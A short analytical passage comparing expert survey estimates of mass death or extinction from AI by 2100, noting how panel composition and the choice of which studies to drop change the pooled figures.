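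The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 12% for mass death through AI by 2100, and the newer LEAP panel's experts gave 2% or 10%, depending on progress. But 60 of the 277 experts in the earlier LEAP round were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The lower figures could therefore reflect who was on the panel rather than a change in expert opinion, which makes a direct comparison less helpful.

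Dropping every study from before 2024 leaves only the AI researchers and the summit attendees in the grid. With equal weights, their arithmetic mean is 17.5%, and pooling their log-odds gives 16%. Dropping the studies of broader events instead leaves a result of 1% or less. An analyst can't do both, because no study in the table is both recent and limited to extinction, apart from Metaculus's running figure, which covers every cause. The LEAP panel could fill the gap by adding a question on extinction from AI and asking its experts how likely they think each pace of progress is.
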